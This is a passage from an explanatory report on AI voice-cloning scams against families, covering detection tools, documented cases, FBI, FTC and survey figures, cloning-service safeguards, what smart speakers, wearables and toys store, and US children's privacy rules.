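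The lack of a warning is less helpful. The detector in the first row misses 6 clones in 100, and Microsoft's detector missed 24 in 100 when the fakes were played through a loudspeaker. A father who takes the lack of a warning as proof that he is talking to Dana could be worse off than if he had no detector.

### Checking the phone instead of the voice

Another approach is to check where a call comes from. Google announced such a feature in June 2026, and Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit (2026), in *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams*, explain how it works. Suppose that Dana is in her father's contacts and a call arrives from her number:

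1. If Dana is really calling, her phone silently sends his phone an encrypted confirmation.
2. If no confirmation arrives, his phone contacts hers to ask whether it is making a call.
3. If her phone answers that it is not, a warning on his screen advises him to hang up.

Google's check compares the call with a fact from Dana's phone instead of analysing the voice, so it works equally well against poor and perfect clones and avoids most of the false alarm problem. It is meant to stop calls that combine a familiar voice with a trusted number, like those in the experiment with seven pairs of relatives or friends.

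Google's fake call detection only works if both people use Google's phone app on Android 12 or later and have Google's contacts and messaging apps installed. Google turned it on by default and began the rollout with its own Pixel phones. Samsung phones will get a built-in version later, according to SecurityBrief's *Google rolls out fake call detection on Android phones* (2026). The feature uses an open messaging standard, so other phone makers could adopt it.

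As Google describes it, the warning depends on a reply from the contact's phone. If Dana's phone is off or has no connection, it presumably cannot reply, and her father may see no warning. So here too, he should not treat the lack of a warning as proof that the call is genuine.

Phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to confirm that a call comes from the number it displays. eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Android Fake Call Detection to Fight AI Voice Scams* lists Google's support for it alongside a feature that helps people spot callers pretending to be their bank.

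None of these checks can show who is speaking when a call comes from an unfamiliar number, and a scammer can easily explain why they are using one. In the FTC's example, the grandson is supposedly calling from jail, so his family wouldn't expect him to use his own phone. A family code word or a call back to his usual number would still work.

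## What is known about cloned-voice scams on families

A news story about a cloned-voice scam usually claims that someone heard a relative's voice on the phone, that software produced the voice, and that the scammer copied it from a particular recording, such as an Instagram video. The victim can vouch only for what she heard. Investigators would need a recording of the call, the scammer's software or a cloning service's records to show that the voice was synthetic. Even a recording of the call might not be enough, because synthetic-speech detectors do much worse on phone audio. Investigators would need the reference clip to show where the voice came from, and the victim has usually never heard that clip.

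The origin of the clip matters most for data retention, and it is the claim with the least evidence behind it.

### What the reported cases establish

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) retells the account that Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, gave to the television station ABC7. In May 2026 a man called her from an unknown number and said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played what sounded like the daughter sobbing that she was scared and sorry, and then the voice cut off. The man asked whether anyone was with Del Mastro and told her not to speak. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. When she couldn't find her daughter at the grocery store where he had promised to release her, she phoned her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

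This is good evidence that Del Mastro heard a voice she took for her daughter's. The headline says scammers cloned it with AI, but the story's evidence for that is how the voice sounded to her, and the police were still investigating in October. Cloning systems have done badly at strong emotion in tests so far, so a real person sobbing could also explain what she heard.

An anonymous post on X, quoted in TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’*, describes a call from a woman who sounded like the poster's wife and wanted the credit card to pay for gas. The wife was at home and drives a Tesla, so the caller was certainly an impostor. The poster thought the replies came too fast for AI and guessed that someone was speaking through a voice filter. That would still be a voice clone in the sense used here, but nobody recorded the call, so the guess cannot be checked.

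The largest reported loss has the weakest support. In *AI Voice Cloning Scams Are Now Draining As Much As $635,000*, Saleem (2026) reports a warning from Chinese authorities about clones made from five seconds of speech, and says that some victims lost as much as 4.3 million yuan ($635,000). The figure comes from a page on the Chinese site mydrivers.com that Saleem also credits with a story about someone earning money from AI music, which suggests the page is a news roundup and not a police report. Saleem names no victim, date or city, and without an identifiable person who heard a cloned voice, the loss does not count as a documented case.

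The best-documented case involved a company. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video call with fake versions of colleagues at the engineering firm Arup. The worker had suspected phishing until the people on the call looked and sounded familiar. Hong Kong police reported the loss and the company has been identified, but the call also used faked video, so the case doesn't show what a cloned voice can do alone.

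| Case | Who heard the voice | Evidence that it was synthetic | Origin of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Mastro, California, 2026 | A named victim | How it sounded to her | Unknown |
| Caller posing as a wife | An anonymous poster | The poster's guess | Unknown |
| 4.3 million yuan, China | Nobody named | An unattributed claim | Unknown |
| Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | An employee | Press account of a police case | Unknown |

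### What the official figures count

Two US agencies collect most of the complaints, and neither publishes a count of confirmed voice clones. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) labels a complaint "AI related" if it contains any reference to AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment fraud, which often involved AI-written chat messages or fake celebrity endorsements, accounted for $632 million of those losses.

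Family emergency calls fall under "confidence/romance", a category that also includes online romance scams. In that category, 626 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $19 million. The report also says that victims lost over $5 million to "distress" scams, which it describes as using voice cloning to mimic a loved one in trouble. It doesn't give the number of complaints or make clear whether the $5 million covers only calls in which the victim mentioned AI. Money's *The Scam Targeting Grandparents That Cost Victims More Than $5 Million* (2026) treats the figure as losses from grandparent scams in general. The article adds that the caller may pose as an authority figure instead of the grandchild, which requires no cloned voice.

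The $5 million could also be too low. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so a fake kidnapping like the one Del Mastro described could be counted as extortion, which includes threats of physical harm. The FBI received 1,764 extortion complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $2.9 million, but doesn't say how many involved a relative's voice. It did not track mentions of AI in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine.

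The FTC sorts its reports by whom the scammer pretended to be. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) gives three years of figures:

| Reports to the FTC | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone posing as family or a friend | 37,340 | 33,759 | 34,377 |
| Someone posing as the government | 197,496 | 228,202 | 265,975 |
| All impostor scams | 761,775 | 856,248 | 845,806 |

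Reports of scammers posing as relatives or friends fell by 8% between 2022 and 2024, while reports of scammers posing as officials rose by 35%. Over the same years, cloning from a few seconds of speech spread from research laboratories to commercial services and free downloads. If cloned voices had made scam calls to families far more common, reports of scammers posing as relatives or friends should have risen.

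This is only weak evidence against a surge. The reports are unverified, the category doesn't separate phone calls from messages, and a scam could become more profitable without generating more reports. However, the FTC's loss figures also suggest there was no surge. The FTC (2025) lists the ten kinds of fraud that cost people aged 60 and over the most in 2024. Family and friend impostors are not on the list, so older people's reported losses to them must have been lower than the $33 million they lost to job scams, which ranked tenth.

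Figures for 2025 are less detailed. The FTC (2026) received more than a million reports of impostor scams that year, with losses of $3.5 billion. According to a second FTC (2026) announcement, people reported losing nearly $1 billion to impostors posing as businesses and about $920 million to those posing as government agencies. The announcement has no separate figure for families.

### What surveys add

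Most fraud victims don't file official complaints. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of fraud victims said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Surveys can include the other victims because they ask people directly.

The best recent survey is Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), produced with the Stop Scams Alliance. Its funders include banks, AT&T and Meta. Gallup asked 5,173 adults, from a panel recruited mainly by random dialling, whether anyone had deceived them into losing money in 2025. About 6% said yes, or roughly 15 million people. Multiplying the number of victims by their average loss of $4,371 gives $68 billion.

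That total depends on a few large losses. Half of the scams respondents described, including those on other household members, cost $500 or less. Gallup's 95% confidence interval for the national total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion.

Gallup also found that 12% of the scams respondents described included "AI or a deepfake". About 57 of 472 respondents reported this, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 15%. The question covered scams of every kind, including fake shops, job offers and investment schemes, and only 15% of the scams began with a phone call. It would therefore be wrong to take 12% of 15 million and report 1.8 million victims of voice cloning.

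Respondents can also be wrong about whether a scam used AI. They will answer no if they never suspected a clone, and none of Malinka's 31 participants noticed the fake message while they were busy with a quiz. They may answer yes after hearing a human impostor, because AI is now a familiar explanation for a voice that turned out to be false, and Barrington's listeners judged a third of genuine recordings to be AI. Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect, but its survey cannot show which error is more common.

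Commercially sponsored surveys need more caution. Athens CEO's *Scams Total $64B in Losses and Impact 7 in 10 Americans* (2025) is a press release for an industry-backed survey. Its loss total is close to Gallup's, but its share of people affected is more than ten times Gallup's 6%. The two surveys presumably define "affected" differently, since Gallup counted only people who personally lost money in a single year. Surveys by companies that sell protection against scams, such as McAfee, deserve even less weight, because high numbers help sell their products and respondents have the same trouble telling whether a voice was cloned.

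Surveys and complaints allow a rough estimate of the cost of distress scams. In Gallup's survey, 20% of scams that cost $2,000 or more were reported to the FTC or federal authorities. The FTC describes a study that compared customer records from nine of its court cases with the complaints it had received. Only 2.0% of victims had complained in cases with average losses under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with higher losses. If the FBI's $5 million is 2% to 20% of the true amount, distress scams cost Americans between $25 million and $250 million in 2025, well under 1% of Gallup's total for all scams. This estimate assumes that families report these calls about as often as other victims report theirs, which nobody has measured.

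A small national total can still include serious losses for individual families. Nearly half of Gallup's respondents said the scam had caused their household at least moderate financial hardship.

### The same scam without a clone

Scammers were making money by impersonating relatives long before anyone could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. In 2018 the FTC counted $41 million in reported losses over 12 months to people posing as relatives or friends, up from $26 million the year before. The median loss was $2,000, but among people aged 70 and over who had sent cash by mail it was $9,000, more than Del Mastro lost.

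The 2018 total is also about eight times the FBI's 2025 figure for distress scams. The agencies collect reports differently, so the gap doesn't mean that the scam has shrunk. The 2018 losses show that scammers had a profitable method that needed no recording of anyone.

In one of Gallup's interviews, a woman in her forties described a scam in which the callers didn't have to sound like anyone she knew. She had posted online that two of her cats were missing. A caller who claimed to be from the sheriff's department transferred her to a supposed emergency vet, who said that one of the cats needed treatment costing about $780. She remembered that the callers had a perfect answer to every question. They seem to have relied on her public post, an official-sounding introduction and her worry about the cats.

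A human caller can sometimes pass for a particular person too. In Barrington's experiment, the typical listener mistook a stranger with a similar voice for the original speaker 11% of the time. A scammer who phones many families needs to fool only a few of them.

So the question for a retention rule is how many losses depend on the clone. Let $b_h$ be the share of relatives who believe a call from a human impostor, and $b_c$ the share who believe the same call with a cloned voice. If everything else about the call stays the same, the share of cloned-call losses that would disappear without the clone is

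$$1 - \frac{b_h}{b_c}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clone convinces 10 relatives in 100. If a human impostor would convince 2, 80% of the losses depend on the clone, but if the impostor would convince 8, only 20% do. In the second case, a scammer who could not get a recording of Dana would have someone else cry into the phone, and most of the losses would still occur.

There is some reason to think the voice matters. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people lower their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. A clone also lets a scammer target a particular family, whose members would otherwise be the most likely to notice a stranger. But Barrington's listeners did not know the speakers, and the calls to seven pairs of relatives and friends used a trusted number as well as the clone. Neither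 experiment supplies the two shares in the formula.

### How hard it is to get a clone made

A scammer who has a recording of someone's voice faces few obstacles to cloning it. In March 2025 the US organisation Consumer Reports assessed six popular voice-cloning products. According to Arshad's summary, its researchers easily cloned a voice from public recordings with four of them, those of ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These companies had no technical means of confirming that the speaker agreed, and only required users to tick a box stating that they had the legal right to clone the voice. The other two companies, Descript and Resemble AI, had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder.

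Services can use a technical check, as PatientDesk AI does by having its users read a random sentence aloud. To pass it, a scammer with only Dana's birthday video would first have to clone her voice elsewhere. A tick box does not stop anyone willing to lie. The gap also affects high-quality clones, since ElevenLabs' service produced the voices in both Barrington's and Lavan's experiments.

Companies may have changed their products since March 2025. Better checks would make cloning less convenient, but a scammer could still use open models on a private computer, where no company can ask for consent. The assessment therefore shows that criminals could easily have cloned a voice in cases like Del Mastro's, but not that they did.

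### Where the samples come from

Most accounts point to social media as the scammers' source. Arshad says scammers can take voice samples from Instagram and TikTok videos, and Money's article says they use personal details from social media. Both methods are plausible, but nobody has traced a reference clip in any of the cases above to a social media account or a device.

Saleem also predicts that such scams will spread as people buy AI glasses, earbuds and pendants, but he gives no example of a scammer using a recording from one of these devices.

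Complaint statistics could not show whether, or how often, scammers clone voices from leaked recordings. The FBI categorizes complaints by type of crime and by whether they mention AI, cryptocurrency or a crime against a child. The FTC categorizes them by whom the scammer impersonated. Neither has a category for the source of a voice sample, which a victim would rarely know. If a scammer cloned Dana's voice from a leaked smart speaker recording, her father's complaint would look the same as if the clip had come from her birthday video. The case for limiting stored speech therefore has to rest on what such recordings make possible.

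### Calling back, code words and getting money back

In three of the cases, someone exposed the impostor through a channel the caller did not control. Del Mastro phoned her daughter, the cat owner's husband phoned the police, and the person who posted on X had his wife in the house. The FTC likewise recommends calling the relative on a known number or checking the story with another relative or a mutual friend.

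These cases show that calling back works when people do it, but not how often they manage it during the call. Del Mastro made the call that ended the deception five hours too late to save her money. Scammers also try to prevent people from checking. According to the FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025), which deals mainly with fake security alerts, they keep people on the phone partly so that they cannot talk to a calmer friend or relative who might see through the lies. The man who called Del Mastro ordered her not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her. A second person in the room with another phone may therefore be the most useful protection, because that person can call the relative while the first stays on the line.

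Calling back can fail if the relative is asleep, on a plane or in a meeting. An unanswered call may even make the story more believable. The FTC's second suggestion, to ask another relative or a mutual friend, matters for both reasons.

Hyun recommends that every family have a code word, which doesn't depend on reaching anyone. The caller has to say a word the family agreed on in advance, and a scammer using a clone of Dana's voice won't know it. This argument is sound, but it isn't a measured result. The seven pairs in the scam-call experiment could think of no other immediate defence, which shows that the idea appeals to people who have just been through such a call, but not that a frightened father would remember to ask for the word.

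A code word can fail in two ways. A father may accept a sobbing caller's excuse of being too upset to remember it, so the word doesn't protect him. Or Dana may really have crashed the car and forgotten a word the family chose three years earlier. The safest rule is probably to treat a missing word as a reason to call back, not as proof of a fake.

Many people see through impostors. In 2024, only 22% of impostor reports to the FTC involved a loss. People aged 60 and over were 62% more likely than younger adults to report a fraud that had cost them nothing, and 13% less likely to report one that had cost them money. These figures partly reflect who files reports, so they don't measure the success rate of any particular defence.

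Acting quickly matters for people who have already paid. The FTC passes some reports to an FBI team that asks banks to freeze transfers. In three 2024 cases the FTC describes, the team froze wires of $49,500, $50,000 and $75,000 from older victims of other kinds of impostor scams. Del Mastro, who wired her money abroad, doesn't expect to get it back. Two thirds of the scam victims in Gallup's survey recovered nothing, and 65% of adults said they would not know where to report a $5,000 loss.

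## What listening devices record and keep

Nobody has traced a scammer's voice sample to a listening device, so the risk from these devices has to be judged by what they store and who could get access to it. A single request to a voice assistant can create a recording, a transcript and several other records, and deleting the recording in an app removes only some of them.

### One request from start to finish

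Suppose Dana says "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes" to an Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, while her son talks in the background. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* and the longer *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describe most of what happens next:

1. The Echo keeps overwriting a short stretch of sound in its memory, while a small program checks it for the acoustic pattern of the word "Alexa".
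2. When the program finds a match, a blue light comes on and the Echo starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers. The stream includes a fraction of a second from before the wake word.
3. A more powerful program on the servers checks for the wake word again. If it finds none, the stream ends.
4. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript.
5. Alexa works out what Dana wants, and for some requests draws on her calendar, contacts or earlier conversations. It may also pass the text to a "skill", an app from an outside developer.
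6. Alexa sets the timer and speaks a reply. The stream closes once the software judges that the exchange is over.

Other assistants work in much the same way but differ in how much speech leaves the room. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), a recording may begin a few seconds before activation, so it could include the end of what Dana was telling her son. Apple handles some Siri requests entirely on the phone. Audio from the others goes to Apple's servers, but the company doesn't store it unless the user opts in, according to its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*.

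Certain Echo speakers can switch lights and plugs on and off without an internet connection. When the connection returns, the speaker sends Amazon the recording, even though it has already carried out the request. The customer can then find the recording in the Alexa history.

### The copies that remain

The companies' policies describe what data can remain after a voice assistant replies. The examples below come from Amazon, Google, Apple, Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*.

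| Record | Example | Could someone clone a voice from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw audio | Meta keeps recordings from its glasses for up to a year | Yes |
| Transcript | Amazon keeps text for 30 days even if the customer chooses not to save recordings | No |
| Voiceprint | Amazon keeps a customer's "voice ID" until 18 months pass without a match | Only with a generator that accepts it |
| Logs | Apple stores the type of request, the device's settings and sometimes its approximate location | No |
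| Backup | Google holds chats for 72 hours, partly in case its systems fail | Yes, if the chat includes audio |
| Reviewed sample | Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years | Yes, if the sample includes audio |
| Training data | OpenAI may go on using clips that a user shared before changing the setting | Yes |
| Outside copy | A radio host can receive an Alexa "Voice Comment" of up to 40 seconds | Yes |

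Amazon doesn't normally give skill developers any audio, but the Voice Comment is an exception. The customer records it on purpose but cannot delete it after sending it. Forty seconds is far more speech than a clone needs.

If Dana deletes the timer request in the Alexa app, Amazon starts removing the recording and transcript from its servers. It may still use them to personalise her service until they are gone. It can keep records of what Alexa did, copies of requests she gave feedback on, and copies it has separated from her account. Systems Amazon trained on the recording stay in use. Data on the Echo itself may not be deleted. Customers with the newer Alexa+ cannot delete their history by voice command, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*.

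Human reviewers listen to some recordings to find the software's mistakes. Amazon describes its sample as extremely small and gives the example of a reviewer noticing that Alexa heard "Boston" when a customer asked about Austin. Meta changes the pitch of recordings for its reviewers, which should make it harder for them to recognise a speaker. This wouldn't protect speakers if someone stole the originals, which presumably keep their real pitch. Apple lets only its own employees hear Siri audio.

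### How often devices record by mistake

The best public measurements of false activations date from 2020. For *When Speakers Are All Ears*, researchers at Northeastern University and Imperial College London played 134 hours of television shows to popular smart speakers and found as many as 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. On some speakers, a tenth of the false activations lasted at least ten seconds. A reference clip of that length gives a cloning model most of what it can use of a voice's timbre.

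Speech seems to cause most of these false activations. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), researchers played several kinds of audio to smart speakers and watched their indicator lights. Sounds other than speech were less likely to activate the speakers, and recordings of dinner parties, which contained fewer words, caused fewer false activations than professional recordings. If a light stayed on for at least two seconds, the researchers assumed that the server had also mistaken the audio for the wake word. Even when a server rejects a false activation, it has already received some audio.

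At a rate of 1.43 false activations per 10,000 words, a household that speaks 20,000 words a day near its smart speaker would set it off by mistake about three times a day, or around 1,000 times a year. This is a rough upper estimate for speakers from 2020. Wake-word software has probably improved since, but there seem to be no comparable measurements for speakers sold in 2025 or 2026.

A newer feature causes mistakes that those tests could not measure. Amazon turns on "Follow Up Mode" when a customer joins Alexa+, so that the customer can keep talking without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may then take speech meant for someone else as a follow-up request. For example, Dana might ask about the weather and then tell her son to find his coat. If she later leaves Alexa+, the mode stays on until she turns it off. OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT's Live voice mode may respond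 when people are talking to each other. Devices could therefore be recording more speech by mistake than in 2020, even if they recognise their wake words better.

Companies do not always delete these recordings at once. Amazon lists them in the customer's history. Google treats an accidental activation like any other if Gemini responds to it. Meta deletes false activations within 90 days of detecting them, but it can keep undetected ones for up to a year along with intended requests. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* says owners should expect a surprising number of recordings in their log even if they rarely use the assistant.

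### Assistants, all-day wearables and toys

A wake-word assistant mostly records short commands. Dana's ten requests a day come to about 30 seconds of speech. Meta's glasses are worn all day but work the same way, since their assistant starts on a wake word or a touch.

If Dana talked for an hour while wearing a pendant that records conversations, it would pick up 120 times as much of her speech as the assistant did, in many moods and with different people. The most important design choice is therefore whether the company keeps the audio after transcribing it.

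Makers of these wearables differ in whether they keep audio. Limitless, which made a recording pendant, stored customers' audio and let them set a time for automatic deletion. Bee, a wearable that Amazon bought in 2025, processes conversations as they happen and stores no audio, according to Amazon, but it keeps transcripts until the user deletes them. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* reports that the device stops recording after 15 minutes of silence if the wearer hasn't pressed its button. Bee also produces daily notes on how the user feels and on "shifts in your relationships".

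Apple has designed a feature called Siri Recap, due in beta by the end of 2026, to keep even less. Apple describes the steps:

1. The watch holds sound in an isolated part of its chip that neither apps nor Apple can access, and passes it in encrypted form to the same kind of compartment in the user's iPhone.
2. The phone transcribes the speech there and condenses the text to less than half its length, removing filler words and signs of the speaker's tone. The chips delete the audio once they have processed it.
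3. Apple's servers turn the condensed text into a short summary without storing either.
4. The summary goes back to the user's devices, where it can delete itself after up to seven days unless the user saves it.

Nothing left after this process could serve as a reference clip. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) contrasts Apple's feature with gadgets that record entire conversations. Apple does not offer the feature to anyone under 18.

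A change of ownership can affect what happens to stored speech. Meta bought Limitless, a much smaller company whose pendant recorded customers' conversations. Limitless then stopped selling the pendant but kept the service running for existing customers in many countries. It withdrew from the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil and several other markets on 5 December 2025, and gave customers there two weeks to download their data before deleting it.

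Talking toys encourage long conversations because a child has no particular task to finish and the toy can answer every remark with another question. If Dana's son talked with one for 20 minutes and did half the talking, it would pick up ten minutes of his speech. For adult speakers, a clone's prosody stops improving after about that much speech.

All three designs record people who never agreed to it. Meta's definition of a voice interaction includes any background sound, so a recording of Dana's request also contains her son. When her father visits, his voice can end up in her history too. He may not know the recordings exist, and he cannot delete them without access to her account. Google asks users to get permission before recording other people in a live conversation with Gemini. Apple's watch plays a chime when the wearer asks for a transcript of the last 15 seconds, but Siri Recap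 notifies the wearer when it starts taking notes.

### What eight products keep

Most of the terms below come from the companies' own policies and announcements. Miko's come from a letter in which two US senators quoted them, and some details on Bee and Meta's glasses come from press reports.

| Product | What the company keeps by default | User's choices | Does it train on the audio? |
|---|---|---|---|
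| Alexa | Audio and text until the user deletes them | Automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months; "Don't save" deletes audio after processing and keeps text for 30 days | Yes, though users can limit this in settings |
| Gemini apps | Audio and text for 18 months | 3 months, 36 months, no limit, or activity off, which cuts it to 72 hours | Only if the user opts in |
| Siri | Text for up to 2 years; no audio | Opting in lets Apple keep audio for up to 2 years | Only if the user opts in |
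| ChatGPT Live voice | Audio for 30 days; text with the chat | Deleting the chat removes both | Only if the user opts in |
| Meta's glasses | Audio and text for up to 1 year | Deletion by hand; most users cannot turn storage off | Yes |
| Bee | Text until the user deletes it; no audio | Deletion of transcripts | No stored audio to use |
| Siri Recap | No audio; summaries on the user's devices | Automatic deletion of summaries after up to 7 days; a schedule for when it runs | No stored audio to use |
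| Miko, a toy robot | Biometric data for up to 3 years after last use | Parents can ask for deletion | Unclear |

The Gemini row covers Google's apps on phones, computers, cars and televisions. Google's home speakers have a separate setting for using recordings to improve the service.

**Alexa.** Until March 2025, owners of three Echo models in the United States could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which processed requests on the device. Tom's Guide's *Amazon is removing this privacy feature from its Echo smart speakers* lists the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and says the option worked only in English. Amazon told these customers that its generative AI features needed the cloud's processing power. According to Gizmodo, Amazon moved anyone who had chosen the old setting to "Don't save recordings" on 28 March. Their speech now goes to Amazon's servers,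 and Amazon deletes it after handling the request. WashU notes that Amazon told the press only a small minority had used the old setting. But those customers must now trust Amazon to delete audio that used to stay in their homes.

Customers who choose "Don't save" also lose voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise who is speaking. Recognising a speaker requires a stored voiceprint, but the software no longer needs the original recordings once it has computed one. Amazon has a reason to want them, because it updates each customer's voiceprint over time and uses recordings to improve recognition. A company could still offer recognition from a few enrolment phrases and delete everything else, so the loss of voice ID looks more like a product decision than a technical limit.

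**Meta's glasses.** Meta moved in the same direction a month later. MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025) reports that Meta emailed owners to say they could no longer turn off the storage of recordings. On the earlier Ray-Ban Stories glasses, customers could turn storage off, and Meta then deleted each recording right after processing it. Voice controls still worked, so they don't depend on keeping recordings.

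**ChatGPT.** OpenAI has one voice mode, called Standard, that deletes audio as soon as it has produced a transcript. OpenAI will retire Standard on 11 December 2026 and move users to Live, which keeps audio for 30 days. When a person dictates a message to send as text, OpenAI keeps the audio for as long as the chat exists, according to *Voice Dictation*, which can be more than 30 days.

**Siri.** The default looks strict, but users can still build up a long record. The new Siri app keeps conversations, synchronised through iCloud, unless the user sets a limit of one year or 30 days, according to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything*. If users opt in to help improve Siri, Apple may keep for more than two years the small share of interactions that people have reviewed, according to its *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*.

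Apple, Google and OpenAI do not train on audio by default, but they may train on transcripts. Whether OpenAI does depends on the user's plan and settings. Keeping audio out of training helps protect against cloning but does little for the privacy of what people said.

### Leaks from talking toys

Researchers and Senate staff found two exposures at toy companies in early 2026, and neither contained children's voices, according to the public accounts.

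In January, security researchers discovered that anyone with a Gmail account could log in to a web console run by Bondu, which makes AI stuffed animals. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) puts the number of exposed chats at 50,000. The number of children may be much lower, since a child who chatted with the toy once a day would produce about 90 logs in three months. Most of the exposed material was text. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, lists transcripts, names, birth dates, family details and the children's preferences. Bondu closed the console soon after the researchers contacted the company and found no sign that anyone else had misused the console, but its quick response doesn't show how long the console had been open.

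The other exposure included audio, but only of the toy's voice. Staff of Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal recorded the network traffic of a Miko 3 robot and found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's spoken replies. In a letter of 11 February, Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office (2026) estimated that the replies came from thousands or tens of thousands of conversations going back to December 2025, but did not give the number of children. The replies often included names and details of what the children had said, according to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, published by Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office. Miko took the files down after receiving the letter.

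Miko had assured the senators in an earlier reply that it practised data minimization. In the letter, they question that and ask why Miko may hold biometric data for three years after a child last uses the toy, and whether deletion also covers backups, logs and suppliers' systems. *AI toys are telling kids how to find knives*, a repost of a news article, quotes a report by the US consumer group PIRG on two toy makers' policies. According to the article, Curio named three companies that may collect children's data, including OpenAI, while Miko listed only broad categories such as business partners and advertisers.

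CloudPets sold stuffed animals that carried voice messages between parents and children, and it kept the recordings. In 2017 the security researcher Troy Hunt reported that the company had left a database open to the internet, with more than 800,000 customer accounts and references to about two million recordings. Few criminals could have cloned a voice from a short message then, but anyone who kept a copy of the recordings could now try it with free software.

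### What an account adds to a voice

A scammer can copy the voice in a clip of an unknown person but can't work out whom to call. A device account can provide that information. Amazon links requests to the customer's account, which also holds orders, reminders, contacts and, for Alexa+ users, emails and documents they have shared. Google's assistant can use call logs, message logs and contacts. These records could help a scammer reach the right relative and tell a believable story.

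Dana's history might contain "call Dad", "remind me that Max has football at five on Thursday" and "what time does my flight leave?" A caller who had these and her contacts would know her father's number, her son's name and when she would be on a plane, unable to answer if her father called back to check. A pendant's transcripts could also contain the family's code word, if someone was wearing the pendant when they chose it.

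Companies can provide the same service without linking this data to a user's name. Siri also sends contact names and relationships such as "my dad" to Apple's servers, but under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the user's account. Someone who stole those transcripts would find one household's requests scattered among many identifiers, though a few requests would still reveal names that people had spoken aloud.

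Separating data from the account it came from protects recordings less well than text, because a voice is itself an identifier. Google and OpenAI both do this with some of the data they use for review or training. Speaker embeddings could undo part of that separation. A thief with a large set of nameless recordings could use similarity scores to group them by speaker, then look for the group that matches a named clip such as Dana's birthday video. Kitchen noise and the number of voices would cause mistakes, but removing Dana's name doesn't make a recording of her voice anonymous.

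## What the law requires for recordings of children's voices

In the United States, a company that records a child under 13 through a toy or app generally needs a parent's consent first, and it may not keep the recording indefinitely. It doesn't need consent if it uses the recording only to answer the child and then deletes it immediately. These requirements come from the FTC's Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule), which carries out a 1998 act of Congress. The FTC amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply. European law protects people of every age, and Illinois has a separate law on voiceprints.

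### Who and what the US rule covers

The current text of the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* in the eCFR defines a child as anyone under 13. The rule applies to commercial online services aimed at children, and to other services whose operators have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's personal information.

Suppose Dana's son Max is seven. A company that sells him an internet-connected talking toy is clearly in the first group. Dana's kitchen speaker is a product for the general public, so Amazon's duties towards Max begin when it knows that a child is using it, for instance because Dana has set up a child profile. If Max only talks in the background while she sets a timer, Amazon probably doesn't know this.

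An audio file containing a child's voice has counted as personal information since 2013. The 2025 amendments added biometric identifiers, including voiceprints. A transcript also counts if the company combines it with an identifier such as the child's name.

The FTC first proposed to cover any "data derived from voice data". According to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), industry groups objected that this phrase was too vague and would hamper connected toys and speech-controlled apps, including those for people with disabilities. The FTC dropped the phrase and named voiceprints instead.

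The FTC also rejected an industry request to cover only identifiers that a company actually uses to recognise someone. The rule covers any biometric identifier that can be used that way. The FTC reasoned that companies could otherwise collect such data and hold it for later, and that violations would be hard to prove. A toy maker that computes a speaker embedding only to separate Max's voice from the television may therefore need consent.

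Commenters also warned the FTC that people could use AI to duplicate biometric data or make deepfakes from it, and the FTC called these concerns compelling. It said the main benefit of the change was protecting children from misuse of data that could identify them for the rest of their lives.

### Consent and retention

A company that wants to keep Max's recordings has to go through these steps with Dana:

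1. It sends her a notice that lists what it will collect, how it will use it and who else will receive it.
2. She consents in a way that makes it likely she is the parent, such as a card transaction, a check of her identity document or a video call with trained staff. A text message with a follow-up is enough if the company does not disclose the data.
3. She can agree to the collection but refuse disclosure to third parties, unless the service cannot work without it. The FTC does not accept advertising or AI training as reasons of that kind, so a company needs her separate consent before it gives recordings to a third party for either purpose.
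4. She can later review what the company holds, order it to delete the data and refuse further collection.

A company may not make a game or other activity conditional on a child giving more personal information than the activity reasonably needs. The FTC treats this ban as applying even when a parent consents.

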